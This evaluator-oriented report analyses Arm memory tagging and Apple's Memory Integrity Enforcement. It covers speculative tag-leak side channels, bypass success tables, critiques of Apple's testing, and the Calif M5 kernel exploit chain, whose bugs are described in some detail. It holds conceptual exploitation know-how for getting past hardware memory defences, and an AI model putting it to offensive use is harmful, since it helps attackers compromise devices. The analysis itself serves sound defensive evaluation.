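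The window is a much bigger obstacle for some targets than for others. Many network services make a system call between one command and the next, so the attacker has to finish within a single command. A scripting engine or a complicated file format lets the attacker do far more before the next system call.

MTE also has an asymmetric mode, which checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously. Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, consider this a poor fit for security because memory corruption generally comes from writes.

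Arm's white paper suggests using asynchronous checks in most released products because they are faster, and synchronous checks for valuable targets such as cryptographic key stores. Chip makers have since moved toward synchronous checks. Noh and colleagues report that Ampere's server processors and Apple's M5 and A19 support only synchronous mode.

Synchronous mode also had a weakness on Linux. If a program passed the kernel a pointer with the wrong tag, the system call returned an ordinary error and the program kept running. Brand wrote a program that repeated a stale access through a system call until the tags happened to match, without ever crashing. A test of synchronous tagging should therefore include system calls that make the kernel follow pointers with the wrong tag.

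The simplest mistake is to leave the checks off. Linux ignores tag mismatches by default, according to the kernel documentation's *Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in AArch64 Linux*. Deliberately triggering a mismatch in the shipped build will show whether the checks are on.

### What tagging does not see

Some attacks get past the check however lucky or unlucky the attacker is:

- **Overflows inside one object.** The whole session record has one tag. If a long display name runs over into the buffer pointer beside it, the tags still match.
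- **Untagged memory.** Original MTE does not check accesses to memory without tags, such as global variables. Large objects may also be untagged. On Android, Scudo skips those above 64 KB and puts inaccessible pages around them instead.
- **Some stack accesses.** For speed, the processor does not check accesses at a fixed distance from the stack pointer, which the compiler can verify in advance. Arm's design assumes that the attacker does not control the stack pointer, so the white paper recommends combining MTE with pointer authentication.
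- **Accesses by other hardware.** Graphics chips and other devices can read and write memory directly. Brand notes that attackers had already used flaws in coprocessors to get round kernel protections.
- **Memory that programs reuse on purpose.** Parts of the Linux kernel allow code to access freed objects by design, so tagging could not protect them when Brand reviewed the kernel in 2023.
- **Logic errors.** If the server makes the wrong user an administrator because of a faulty rule, every pointer involved is valid.
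- **Pointers whose tag the attacker knows or chooses.** Someone who can read a tagged pointer and alter another one can make a pointer that passes.

The last gap is wider in the Linux kernel. The kernel has to build some pointers from raw physical addresses, so it does not check pointers with tag 15. Reserving this tag barely changes the odds of a blind guess, but an attacker who can forge a kernel pointer can use the tag to reach any address without guessing. Brand also thought a single write might be enough to turn off the kernel's tag checking altogether.

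### What Enhanced MTE changes

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) explains why the company did not adopt Arm's original MTE. Apple's engineers judged some of its weaknesses unacceptable in a live defence and worked with Arm on a revision, which became Enhanced MTE (EMTE) in 2022.

Their main complaint was that under original MTE, the processor did not check accesses to untagged memory. Suppose the group-name buffer is tagged but the server keeps its list of administrators in an untagged global variable. An attacker with an out-of-bounds write from the buffer could change the list directly. Under EMTE, an access from a tagged region to untagged memory succeeds only if the attacker knows that region's tag. This matters most for data-only attacks, since global variables often hold settings and permissions.

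EMTE therefore checks more accesses, but it does not make a guessed tag less likely to match. It also does not catch an overflow within a single object. Apple lists such overflows among the few bugs that its full system does not stop, and calls them extremely rare.

Apple's other objection was to the delay in asynchronous mode between a bad memory access and its detection, so it used only synchronous mode. It also had to keep the tags secret, which the EMTE specification cannot ensure by itself because secrecy depends on how the processor behaves during speculative execution.

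### Learning a tag without a crash

A wrong tag causes no crash during speculative execution, just as a wrong signature causes none in the PACMAN attack. If right and wrong tags leave different traces, an attacker can try all 16 tags without risking a crash.

Brand looked for such a difference in 2023. The test made the processor mispredict a branch, access memory through a pointer with a right or wrong tag, and continue for as long as it could. The results for the two cases were indistinguishable, and Brand concluded that the tag "probably" had no measurable effect.

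Two teams then found one. In *Sticky Tags*, Gorter, Kroes and colleagues tested a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 8 Pro. After a mispredicted branch, the processor accessed memory through the pointer under test and then accessed a second location. The researchers could time access to that second location to tell whether it was in the cache. It was always there if the pointer's tag was right, but sometimes missing if the tag was wrong, and more often missing as they added failed checks. One failed check produced a detectable difference on the Samsung, though only 0.2%, while the Pixel needed two. The team did not turn this signal into a complete exploit.

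Kim and colleagues, working independently, also found that a single check made no difference on the Pixel 8, while two or more did. Brand's test used a single check, which may be why it found nothing, though the hardware was also different. A negative result like this applies only to the chip and instruction patterns tested.

The teams disagree about the cause. Gorter and colleagues suspected that failed checks create congestion in the memory system. Kim and colleagues switched off possible causes one at a time and found that, after a mismatch, the processor cuts back both speculative work and prefetching (loading data likely to be needed soon). They suspect the designers did this for speed, since a mismatch suggests that the processor has taken a wrong path.

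They also found a second leak on another of the phone's processor cores. When a program writes a value and reads it straight back, the processor normally forwards the value without waiting for memory. After a failed tag check, it sometimes doesn't, and an attacker can detect the difference. A fuzzer they wrote found variants of the first leak within one to two hours, with no prior knowledge of them, so automated attackers could search for such patterns too.

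### TikTag against Chrome and Linux

To turn a leak into a bypass, the attacker learns the tags of the vulnerable object and the target object. If the tags differ, the attacker frees and reallocates the target until they match, and only then triggers the bug. Kim and colleagues ran each attack 100 times on Pixel 8 phones.

| Target | Task | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8, run alone | Learn one tag | 100% | 3.04 s |
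| | Overflow, 16 random tags | 98% | 13.52 s |
| | Overflow, odd and even tags | Not possible | n/a |
| | Use-after-free, 16 random tags | 97% | 10.66 s |
| | Use-after-free, odd and even tags | 98% | 6.09 s |
| Chromium, the browser Chrome is built on | Learn one tag | 95% | 2.54 s |
| | Overflow | 97% | 16.11 s |
| | Use-after-free | 95% | 21.90 s |
| Linux kernel, altered sound-timer function | Learn one tag | 100% | 3.38 s |
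| | Use-after-free | 97% | 6.86 s |

A blind guess at the tag would have succeeded about 6% of the time and crashed the target otherwise. With the leak, the attacks on random tags succeeded at least 95% of the time, within half a minute.

The two odd-and-even rows show which guarantees depend on keeping tags secret. Knowing the tags did not help the attacker with the overflow, because the allocator never gives neighbouring allocations the same tag. The odd-and-even setting made the use-after-free attack over 40% faster, because the attacker had to wait for a match among eight possible tags instead of 16.

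These are best-case results for the attacker. The researchers planted the memory bugs and added functions that made it easy to allocate and locate objects. In Chromium, they had to clear the processor's cache with a special instruction because the usual JavaScript method did not work reliably on Android. In the kernel, they found one promising function in the existing code, but an early exit made the leak unreachable. They removed the early exit, which they describe as an unrealistic change. Several other kernel functions looked suitable but showed no measurable difference.

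The leak in the hardware is well established, the browser attack is close to practical, and the kernel attack still needs a usable piece of code. Any kernel update could introduce that code. One function leaked nothing when called normally but did leak when the researchers moved it to a simpler system call.

### Two ways to repair the leak

Kim and colleagues propose hardware and software changes to keep tags secret. In hardware, the processor should continue executing speculatively and forwarding recently written values to later reads, whether or not the tags match. In software, developers can insert barriers that stop speculative execution, though these could slow a browser considerably. They can also add harmless instructions that disrupt the timing a leak needs. The team also suggests confining V8's speculative accesses to its sandbox and searching compiled kernels for code that leaks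 tags, since a compiler can create such code by rearranging instructions.

Apple says it designed its chips from the start so that tag values cannot influence speculative execution. An evaluator can test this claim by running both teams' patterns on an A19 or M5 with correct and incorrect tags.

Gorter and colleagues propose StickyTags, a system that doesn't rely on keeping tags secret. It sorts objects by size and gives the slots for each size fixed tags in rotation, from 0 to 15, then 0 again. The 15 neighbours on each side of an object all have different tags from it, so an overflow has to skip all of them to reach a match. This creates a guard zone in each direction of 240 bytes for the smallest objects, which are 16 bytes, and 3.75 MB for the largest, which are 262 KB. Within that zone, knowing the tags doesn't help an attacker. StickyTags fully stopped seven of the eight real overflow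 bugs in the team's test.

The drawback of StickyTags is that tags no longer change when memory is reused. If the attacker's message takes the slot of the freed session record, the stale pointer's tag always matches. The design leaves use-after-frees to other defences, so it suits a product that has one but is a poor choice for a product that relies on tagging to stop them.

### What Arm and Google replied

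Arm does not consider the leak a flaw in the architecture. Kovacs of SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that tags "are not expected to be a secret to software in the address space". On this view, tagging provides a few guaranteed defences and a larger number of probabilistic ones, and Arm never meant the probabilistic ones to stop an interactive attacker who can leak or repeatedly guess tags.

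Arm's earlier white paper presents MTE as a way to find bugs in testing, but also suggests that such mitigations "may prevent a large class of security vulnerabilities from being exploitable". In May 2024, the listing for Arm's article *Speculative Oracles on Memory Tagging* described MTE as "a debugging aid". Arm revised the description of MTE in its security notice about StickyTags on the same day. Buyers who need a defence against attackers should not assume that Arm promises one.

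Kim and colleagues report that Google's Chrome and Android teams responded differently. The Chrome team acknowledged the problem but decided against a fix, because V8's sandbox is not meant to keep memory contents or tags confidential. Chrome's tagging defence was also off by default at the time. The Android team accepted the leak as a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8, paid a bounty and decided to address it in Android's own tagging defence. Kim told SC Media that Google still considered MTE strong against attackers who cannot run code on the target and get only one or a few attempts.

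### What a 1-in-16 chance is worth

One reason to doubt memory tagging is that a 4-bit tag has only 16 possible values, which makes it 4,096 times easier to guess than a 16-bit pointer signature. Gorter and colleagues point out that servers, browsers and even the Linux kernel in its default configuration can survive some crashes, so an attacker can guess again. An attacker who can run code near the target may not need to guess.

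Noh and colleagues defend tagging by arguing that exploits are valuable only if they work quietly. Their example is spyware that infects a phone without its owner clicking anything. If the spyware repeatedly crashes an app before it gets in, the owner may notice, and the crash reports can lead the developer to the bug. High-end vulnerabilities of this kind cost millions of dollars, which spyware sellers recover by using each one many times. A protection that exposes the bug in 15 of 16 attempts threatens that business even though it does not stop every attack.

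Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different attackers. Before either leak was public, Brand assessed four kinds of attack and found large differences between them.

| Attack | Learning the tags | Beating asynchronous checks without the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Web page against Chrome's page-rendering process | Trivial and reusable | Probably trivial and reusable |
| Hijacked rendering process against a more privileged part of Chrome | Probably possible in many cases | Probably possible in many cases, with fewer usable bugs |
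| Android app against a system service | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |
| Message sent to a phone's messaging app | Probably impossible in most cases | Very few bugs good enough |

In all four cases, Brand expected ways to bypass synchronous checks without knowing the tags to be rare, and thought developers could eventually fix them. TikTag supports the first row. A web page can run an attacker's JavaScript, which can train the processor and time its cache. An attacker who can only send a message has no such tools and may get only one attempt, so the 1-in-16 odds of guessing a tag hold up much better there. In 2023, Brand still called MTE "by far the most promising path forward" for C and C++, mainly because it acts at the first dangerous access, while accepting that it would not end memory-corruption exploits.

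The case for tagging also depends on what happens after a failed check. If the system silently restarts the app and nobody reads the crash reports, the attacker loses only a few seconds and the bug stays secret. An evaluator can test this by causing a tag failure on a production device and checking whether the report leaves the device, whether it identifies the failure as a tag mismatch, and how long it takes to reach someone who can fix the bug.

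## Judging a vendor's own evaluation: Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement

Few buyers can measure tag leaks on a phone's processor, so most rely on what the vendor reports about its own tests. Apple made the boldest such claim in September 2025, when it announced MIE with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. Apple said its staff had spent five years trying to break MIE and could not get a single known exploit chain working again. There is no good reason to doubt that result, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks than about old ones.

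### How the parts fit together

MIE's first layer is a set of software allocators that use an object's type to decide where to put it in memory. Apple's typed allocators are kalloc_type in the kernel, xzone malloc in ordinary programs and libpas in WebKit. The attack on the chat server worked because a message could take over the memory of a freed session record. A typed allocator keeps messages and session records on different pages of memory, so the attacker can't easily place a message where the stale pointer points.

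A page on iOS is 16 KB, enough for hundreds of small session records, and the allocator cannot use page protections to separate records on the same page. The attacker could still get the server to put another user's record, perhaps an administrator's, in the freed slot. The stale pointer would then lead to that genuine record. EMTE covers this gap because it gives neighbouring records different tags and gives a reused slot a new tag.

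When a tag matches by chance, the typed allocator also usually limits the attacker to another object of the same type, rather than a fake object filled with bytes the attacker chose. Tag checks slow the processor, so Apple uses EMTE only for the smaller allocations that page protections cannot separate. Its engineers estimated how many checks this would require and designed the A19 chip to handle them.

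Protection depends on the device and the program. Older iPhones have the typed allocators but not EMTE. On the iPhone 17, Apple turned MIE on for the kernel and more than 70 other processes, but outside developers have to opt in. *Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) on iOS Deep Dive*, by the training company 8kSec, examined the iOS 26.1 kernel and found 12 places that call the tag-setting code, including the kernel's main allocator and its networking code. This shows that Apple shipped tagging across the kernel, but not how well the tagging resists attack.

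### Keeping the tags secret

Apple's first measure for keeping tags secret is to protect the memory that holds them. *Operating system integrity*, a page of Apple's security guide, describes the Secure Page Table Monitor (SPTM), which runs with more privilege than the kernel. It controls the page tables, which translate the addresses programs use into physical memory locations. Apple uses it to protect the stored tags and the kernel allocator's records, even from an attacker who has taken over the kernel. A separate, less privileged component decides which code may run, so a flaw in that component doesn't automatically give an attacker control of the page tables.

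Apple also applies an app's tag rules when the kernel reads or writes memory for that app. This should block the method Brand found on Linux, where a program could retry a stale access through system calls without crashing.

Apple lists three more ways for an attacker to learn a tag. One is the timing leak that Gorter, Kim and their colleagues found on Pixel phones, which Apple says its chips do not have. Another is to work out the hidden internal state of the pseudo-random generator that the allocator uses to pick tags. An attacker who saw enough tags might be able to do this and predict the next ones. Apple re-seeds the generator frequently, though it does not say how often. Each re-seeding replaces the state, so the attacker has to start again.

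The third is Spectre variant 1 (V1), a weakness in how processors handle conditional branches. For example, the chat server might check that a message number is within range before fetching the message. During speculative execution, the processor may fetch something far outside the range and leave a trace of it. If it fetches a tagged pointer, the attacker can learn the pointer's tag.

Apple considers the general fixes for V1 too slow. Its own fix uses type separation to limit what each vulnerable code sequence can reach. Apple says attackers would typically need 25 or more sequences to reach an "exploitability rate" above 95%, which could mean that more than 95% of bugs are exploitable or that attacks succeed more than 95% of the time. An attacker who finds a working combination can use it on every phone if the rate depends only on the bug, but risks failure with every victim if it depends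 on luck on each phone.

The figure of 25 also applies to an attacker who wants a 95% chance of success. If the sequences are independent and equally likely to succeed, each has about an 11% chance. Five sequences would then give the attacker a 45% chance, and ten a 70% chance. This is only a rough guide, because real sequences are unlikely to be equal or independent, and Apple has not published its calculation.

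Apple also acknowledges that an attacker may need fewer sequences if one of them is related to the bug. Attackers choose which bugs to use, so they can look for a bug and a related sequence together, and automated tools can do much of that search.

### Five years of attacks by Apple's own team

Apple's offensive research team worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, attacking the design first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype chips.

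The team began with exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple's systems, and tried to rebuild and adapt them to work under MIE. Apple recognised that this test was not hard enough, because the original attackers did not have to plan for MIE. So the team also picked newer vulnerabilities that it thought had the best chance of surviving MIE, and listed every way to exploit each one.

The team could not restore any of the chains, even by swapping in different bugs. Apple published a chart of six real chains that marks where the allocators, EMTE or both stop each one. MIE acts early, when the attacker can still do very little. According to Apple, breaking one step often ruins the whole plan, and the attacker has to start again with new bugs. Some memory-corruption effects survived, but Apple calls them unreliable and too weak to build an exploit on.

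Six chains are a small sample. Even if attackers could adapt 39% of all chains to MIE, a random sample of six would include none of those about one time in 20. To rule out a rate above 5% with similar confidence, the team would need 59 failures in a row. Apple tested more chains than the six it charted, but it does not give the total. The sample was also not random, which in one respect makes the result stronger, because the team deliberately looked for bugs likely to survive.

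The testers also helped shape the design. Apple says their work let it remove entire attack strategies before release. This was a good way to build MIE, but it makes the final result less surprising, because the engineers had already blocked the techniques the testers knew. A team with no part in the design might try other techniques.

Apple also calls the effort involved "substantial" without giving a number, and it has not published the failed attempts. Those would be useful because an "unreliable" effect could work once in 16 tries or once in a million, and the difference matters if an attacker can retry unnoticed.

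Apple does not mention AI attackers. As Calif puts it, Apple built MIE "in a world before Mythos Preview". Listing every way to exploit a bug takes people a long time, so a human team has to choose a few promising bugs. AI agents could try to do this for every bug in a software release, including those an expert would dismiss at a glance.

### How rare is "extremely rare"?

Apple concedes that MIE can fail to stop an overflow within a single allocation, such as the long display name that runs into the buffer pointer. The typed allocators don't help, because they treat the whole session record as one object. Apple calls such bugs "extremely rare" and expects even fewer to lead to a complete exploit, but gives no figures.

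Even if few bugs survive MIE, attackers who find enough bugs can still end up with a useful number that do. In September 2026, Apple fixed 273 vulnerabilities across its products. Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026) treats this number as part of a "new normal" of AI-assisted discovery. If 1 bug in 200 survived MIE, an attacker with 20 bugs would have about a 10% chance of holding at least one that survives, while an attacker with 273 would have a 75% chance.

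The rate of 1 in 200 is only an example, and Apple's 273 fixes include flaws unrelated to memory corruption. Apple also benefits when AI finds bugs, since it can fix them before attackers use them. But a buyer cannot tell from the words "extremely rare" whether Apple or attackers will find the surviving bugs first. Apple could help by publishing the share of a year's fixed memory-corruption bugs that would have survived Memory Integrity Enforcement.

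### Tracing the claim about Coruna and DarkSword

In March 2026, security researchers described two iPhone hacking kits that had spread well beyond their first users. According to Axios' *iPhone spyware is everyone's problem now* (2026), developers built one kit, Coruna, for a government customer, and it later reached a Chinese criminal group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that spyware sellers and suspected state groups had used the other kit, DarkSword, since at least November 2025 to infect iPhones through fake or compromised websites.

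Two months later, Calif wrote that Apple's research showed MIE disrupting every public iOS exploit chain, and named these two kits as examples. Calif linked to Apple's September 2025 account, which doesn't mention either kit because it was published six months before they became public. In it, Apple also doesn't claim to cover every public chain.

A later source for the claim about the kits is Mashable's *Apple responds to DarkSword spyware, the hacker tool targeting iPhones* (2026), which reports, based on information from Apple, that MIE protected iPhone 17 users from these attacks. The article does not quote Apple on this point or describe a test. Apple's support page about the attacks, *Update iOS to protect your iPhone from web attacks*, credits software updates, the blocking of malicious sites and Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts what the phone can do. It does not mention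 MIE.

A simpler reason DarkSword did not infect the iPhone 17 is that the kit did not support the phone's software. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the kit supported only iOS 18.4 to 18.7, and the iPhone 17 came out with iOS 26. The kit the researchers found therefore did not test MIE.

Coruna raises the same problem with Lockdown Mode. The mobile security company iVerify told Axios that Coruna stops by itself if Lockdown Mode is on. This kept Lockdown Mode users safe, but we can't tell whether the exploit would have worked against them, because its developers chose not to try.

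DarkSword could still be used to test MIE. It uses six vulnerabilities, and according to Google's list of fixes, Apple did not patch five of them in iOS 26 until versions 26.1 to 26.3. Those five cover every stage of the attack, from the browser to the kernel. A tester could adapt the kit to iOS 26.0 and run it on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17. If it took over the iPhone 16 but caused a tag mismatch on the iPhone 17, that would show that MIE stopped the attack, and the crash would show which step failed.

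MIE would probably not stop every step, but it would need to block only one essential step to stop the attack. One of the five flaws causes out-of-bounds accesses in Safari's graphics process, an error of the kind that tagging can catch. Another bypasses pointer authentication, and a third is a mistake in how the kernel shares memory between processes, which might involve only valid pointers.

Two of the three malware families that attackers installed with DarkSword delete the phone's crash reports. If a tag mismatch stopped the attack before the malware was installed, the crash report would also remain for Apple to find.

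The kit also shows how attackers can avoid a protection without defeating it. On iPhones, SPTM helps prevent unsigned programs from running. DarkSword's developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, so they did not need to run an unsigned program or look for a flaw in SPTM.

Some evidence comes from outside Apple. Elcomsoft, a forensic software company, reports in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its data extraction tool works on devices with older chips but fails on the A19 and M5. It attributes the failure to security features built into the newer hardware. Elcomsoft has a commercial reason to succeed, so its failure is some evidence that MIE works, although other differences in the newer chips might explain it. iVerify's table of iOS protections and related public exploits lists no exploits for MIE, which may be because MIE is strong or because it is new.

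### Small changes that undo a guarantee

The results of even a careful test apply only to the setting tested. Jacobs and colleagues call a defence fragile if it can fail when an assumption about its setting, its attackers or the defences around it no longer holds. They mapped 40 defences onto their graph of exploit steps, then changed some of the assumptions.

One example is SoftBound, a compiler-based scheme that checks the bounds of memory accesses. Developers can make it faster by checking only writes, on the theory that reads do not corrupt memory. In the model, this change reopened all four attacks that researchers had already found against write-only checking. An attacker can use an out-of-bounds read to make the program load the wrong pointer or treat the attacker's data as a pointer. The program then follows that pointer, even though no earlier write went out of bounds.

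Moving a defence to different hardware can weaken it just as much. Control-flow defences assume that an attacker cannot overwrite the program's code, which is normally true on a main processor. Many graphics processors lack that protection. When the researchers removed this protection from the model, every defence against control-flow hijacking became fragile, because the attacker could rewrite the code without changing the code pointers. Defences that stop the first bad memory access were unaffected, which supports Apple's decision to stop attacks early.

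The researchers also explain why so few defences worked well alongside Rust. The four combinations that worked well all prevent invalid pointers from arising. Most of the others let an invalid pointer exist and check it when C code uses it, so Rust code can receive the pointer and use it unchecked. Memory tagging also checks pointers on use, but the processor does the checking, whatever language the code was written in. Tagging should therefore avoid this gap if it is on for the whole process. The researchers did not model MIE, so this still needs testing.

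Apple's reported MIE results for iPhone exploit chains don't automatically apply to Macs. Apple requires code to be signed and trusted on all its platforms except macOS, which is meant to run any code. An attacker on a Mac can therefore start with their own program, as Calif did on the M5.

Jacobs and colleagues mark each exploit step as blocked or open, so their model does not capture partial gaps, such as overflows within one object, which they leave to future experiments. Apple gives no rate for these overflows, so a buyer cannot learn from either source how large that gap is.

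### Criteria for a sound mitigation test

The table applies seven criteria to Apple's evaluation. The last column lists evidence that Apple or an outside tester could still publish.

| Criterion | Does Apple's published test meet it? | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers know the design and adapt to it | Yes | The number of people and hours, and the rule for giving up |
| The same attack works when the protection is off | Partly; the older chains had worked in real attacks | Matching runs on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 with the same iOS version |
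| Someone other than the vendor chooses the bugs | No | A random sample of recently fixed bugs, plus some that outsiders pick |
| A team with no part in the design runs the final test | Not reported | An outside team with full documentation and research devices |
| The testers publish failures and partial successes | No | For each bug, the primitives that survived and how often they worked |
| The results name the device, build and starting access | Only in general terms | A completed claim sheet for each chain |
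| AI agents take part | Not reported | Runs by agents alone and by agents with experts, on the same bugs and budget |

Apple has a fair reason to keep some of this private, since a list of surviving effects would help attackers. But it could publish totals and success rates without describing the bugs, and release the details once it has fixed them.

In July 2026, outsiders began to supply some of the missing evidence. In *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, Calif described the two bugs behind its Mac exploit and invited others to exploit them before it presented its own method in August. The challenge is a good way to compare attackers because different teams, with or without AI, could attack the same bugs under MIE, and Calif already knew that the bugs could be exploited. It can't show what share of bugs MIE stops, because Calif chose two that it had already exploited.

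## Analysing complete exploits on protected hardware

Apple's failed attempts to attack MIE suggest that it is hard to beat, but a single working exploit proves that it can be beaten. An analyst can also learn why the protection failed by working out which checks applied at each step of the exploit and why they did not stop it. Calif's description of its two bugs makes this possible for the early steps of the M5 exploit, but Calif has not published the later steps.

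### The two bugs behind the M5 exploit

Both bugs are in the code that macOS uses to connect to file servers. The attacker needs an unprivileged account on the Mac and control of a server that the Mac connects to.

Calif identifies the main bug as CVE-2026-64704, a type confusion in the client for SMB, a common file-sharing protocol. In a type confusion, a program treats one kind of object as another. When the kernel sends the server a certain request, it keeps a small record, one field of which holds a number chosen by the user's program. When the reply arrives, the kernel determines the record's type from a label in the reply, rather than keeping track of the type itself. A malicious server can send the label for a different type, in which the same field holds a pointer. The kernel then treats the attacker's number as a memory address and operates on whatever is there.

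The other bug, CVE-2026-64699, leaks kernel memory to user programs through the client for WebDAV, a protocol for sharing files over the web. The kernel reserves a large buffer for part of a file but does not clear its old contents. A malicious server can report success while sending no data. The kernel then gives the user's program as many bytes as it requested, including data left over from earlier kernel activity, which can contain pointers.

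### Why the tag checks did not stop them

The WebDAV leak causes no tag mismatch, because the kernel reads its own buffer, within bounds, through the right pointer. The problem is the buffer's contents, which tags carry no information about.

The type confusion also begins with a valid access. The kernel reads its own record, which is still in use, through a valid pointer. A typed allocator doesn't help either, because the memory holds the same record throughout and the kernel just treats it as a different type. The record is also on the kernel's stack, which the allocator doesn't manage.

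Tagging could first make a difference when the kernel uses the attacker's number as a pointer. The number fills all 64 bits of the pointer, including the four that hold the tag. If the attacker aims at tagged memory and has to guess the tag, most guesses will crash the Mac. The leak can make guessing unnecessary, as it did in the chat server, because a leaked pointer includes its tag.

Alternatively, the attacker could target untagged memory. EMTE makes it harder to reach untagged memory from a tagged object, but an attacker who chooses the whole pointer can probably set the top bits that untagged memory requires. Calif has not said which kind of memory it targeted. In either case, the attacker does not need the timing leaks that Apple worked to remove from its chips, because an ordinary software bug discloses kernel memory directly.

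Pointer authentication could have stopped the attack at this step. If the kernel had signed the pointer in the record, the attacker's number would have failed the signature check, but the kernel evidently used the pointer unsigned.

Two small software changes would also have been enough: clearing the buffer before use and remembering which type of record the kernel had created. An evaluator can search a product for code that hands uncleared buffers to users or uses an outside party's label to interpret an internal object. Both mistakes deserve attention even on hardware with the best tagging.

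### Why the chain changed only data

According to Calif, an attacker can combine the two bugs to read and write kernel memory. On older systems, the obvious next step was to find the record that holds a process's user ID and change the ID to 0 (root), which would give the process full administrator access.

ironPeak's *Pardon MIE?* (2026), an outside analysis of Apple's kernel, explains why this no longer works directly. Apple keeps user credentials in read-only zones, along with sandbox and code-signing records. The processor refuses to write to these pages, even when the kernel itself tries. Only one kernel function may change them, by making a page writable for a moment, and the Secure Page Table Monitor rejects attempts by any other code.

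Pointer authentication obstructs the other familiar route, hijacking the kernel's control flow. Calif describes its chain as data-only, so the chain did not need to forge a signed code pointer. To get past the read-only zones as well, the chain must have either changed other data that leads to root or made the kernel change the credentials through its own authorised function. Calif has not revealed which. Its July account also says that the two bugs can lead to code execution, which sounds different from the ending it described in May. The bugs may allow both, or Calif may have used "code execution" loosely to mean control of the system.

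An exploit that avoids code pointers suggests that protecting them has some effect. But it doesn't prove that pointer authentication blocked Calif, because a data-only route may simply have been shorter. To tell the difference, an evaluator would need to know whether the team tried to hijack control flow and failed.

### What the exploit shows about MIE

The exploit shows that at least one pair of bugs could defeat kernel MIE on an M5 running macOS 26.4.1. Calif ran it directly on the hardware and started with only normal system calls. To Calif's knowledge, it was the first public kernel exploit on a Mac with MIE.

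It shows much less about what MIE blocked, because Calif has published no list of failed attempts. Calif credits MIE with stopping many classes of bugs and calls this pair "especially, though not uniquely, powerful" for exploiting a modern Apple kernel. So the pair isn't representative of kernel bugs in general, though Calif expects other bugs to work too.

The title of Calif's Black Hat talk hints at the failures, but it is too little to base a survival rate on. A link in Twinkle (2026), in *Calif MIE, Part I*, gives it as "Apple macOS kernel exploitation with MIE: building on the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities". The "ashes" could be about 100 bugs that MIE had made useless, bugs that Apple had fixed, or years of earlier work. If the first reading is right, roughly 2 bugs in 100 survived, which would be the most useful number anyone has published about MIE.

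The exploit also has no control to show how much work MIE added. Calif reports that going from the discovery of the bugs to a polished exploit took about five days, but not how long the same team would have needed on an M4 Mac, which runs the same version of macOS without tagging. MIE added one day if the M4 exploit would have taken four days, but multiplied the work many times over if it would have taken four hours. Calif's bugs are well suited to this comparison because they are in software that both Macs run.

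Calif planned to present the whole exploit at Black Hat on 5 August 2026 and then publish a complete technical report, which it had described in May as 55 pages long. In mid-November, Calif's list of its Apple research still did not include the report. Until it comes out, the claim that the two bugs exist is better supported than the claim that they defeat MIE. Apple has fixed both bugs, and Calif has published the faulty source code, so anyone can check them. The evidence that the exploit works on a Mac with MIE on is mainly Calif's own account and a video.

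Calif has a commercial interest in that account. It sells security services, including AI security and security engineering, and an exploit that beats Apple's best protection is good advertising. That interest is a reason to be more careful with the claims that outsiders can't check, such as the timeline and how much the AI contributed. It doesn't justify assuming that the exploit is fake, especially as Calif handed its research to Apple in person and Apple then fixed the bugs.

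### What the model did and what the experts did

The exploit had three named human contributors. Bruce Dang found the bugs on 25 April, Dion Blazakis joined two days later, and Josh Maine built the tooling. Claude Mythos Preview helped identify the bugs and assisted throughout the exploit's development.

Calif says Mythos Preview found the bugs quickly because they belong to known classes. In Calif's experience, once the model has learned to attack one class of problem, it can apply the method to nearly any problem in that class. MIE was new, so getting past it without human help was harder, and the experts contributed most there. This division of work is plausible, because relying on the wrong label is a familiar parser error and very few people had written publicly about exploiting a kernel under MIE.

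Calif has not published the model's transcripts, its token use or the number of suggestions the experts rejected, so we can't say whether the model did most of the exploit work with a few hints or mainly saved the experts typing. Calif presents the result as a test of what the best models can do when paired with experts. It did not run the same task with experts alone or with the model alone, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

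The five-day count also leaves out earlier work, including any search for the bugs, because it starts when Dang found them. Calif had already been studying how AI could help build exploits that survive memory tagging, although it describes this attack path as an accidental discovery. It had been reporting bugs to Apple since March and had reported 38 by late July. Few attackers start with that much preparation. Few could have used the same model in April 2026 either. Anthropic had given only a handful of companies access to it, as TechRadar's *This work is a glimpse of what is coming* reports, and Calif was one of them.

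### Mistakes in accounts of the exploit

The most common mistake is to name the wrong bug. Calif's M5 exploit, announced on 14 May 2026, used two bugs that Apple fixed in macOS 26.6 on 27 July. CVE-2026-28952 is easily mistaken for one of them because Apple fixed it in macOS 26.5, three days before the announcement, and credited Calif, working with Claude and Anthropic Research.

ironPeak compared the kernels of macOS 26.4.1 and 26.5 and found that CVE-2026-28952 was in the one function that may write to the read-only zones. Before writing, the function adds the length of the data to the starting address to check that the result stays within bounds. If the length is large enough, the sum exceeds 64 bits and wraps around to a small number, which passes the check. ironPeak states plainly that this bug was not part of Calif's chain. But the article goes on to explain how the bug "bypasses" MIE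 and to sketch a complete attack, so a hurried reader could easily take the sketch for Calif's method.

The sketch is guesswork, and the copy it describes would almost certainly crash the Mac. Although kernel addresses are near the top of the 64-bit range, the length would have to be about two trillion bytes for the address plus the length to wrap around, and a copy that long would almost certainly run into memory it could not write to. In its entry, Apple says only that an app might cause "unexpected system termination". ironPeak also suggested that the chain might have used a leak from the kernel's handling of thread names, because Apple had fixed such bugs in the same update, but Calif's leak turned out to be in WebDAV. The timing of a fix is weak evidence that a particular exploit used the bug.

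ironPeak's broader argument doesn't depend on the sketch. As tagging and read-only pages protect more of the kernel, the few functions with permission to change protected data become more attractive targets. If an attacker can make such a function write the wrong data to the right place, every access will have a valid tag and an authorised writer. An evaluator should therefore list these functions and test how they handle bad arguments.

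Another easy mistake when summarising Calif's May post is to attribute to Calif a claim from a reader's letter at the foot of the page. In the letter, which begins "Dear Calif Team", the reader congratulates the team on a "120-hour" success and praises them for using a side channel to learn EMTE tags, turning a 6.25% chance into a certainty. Calif's own text mentions no side channel, and the bugs it published in July include a direct memory leak. The letter is therefore not evidence that Apple's chips leak tags.

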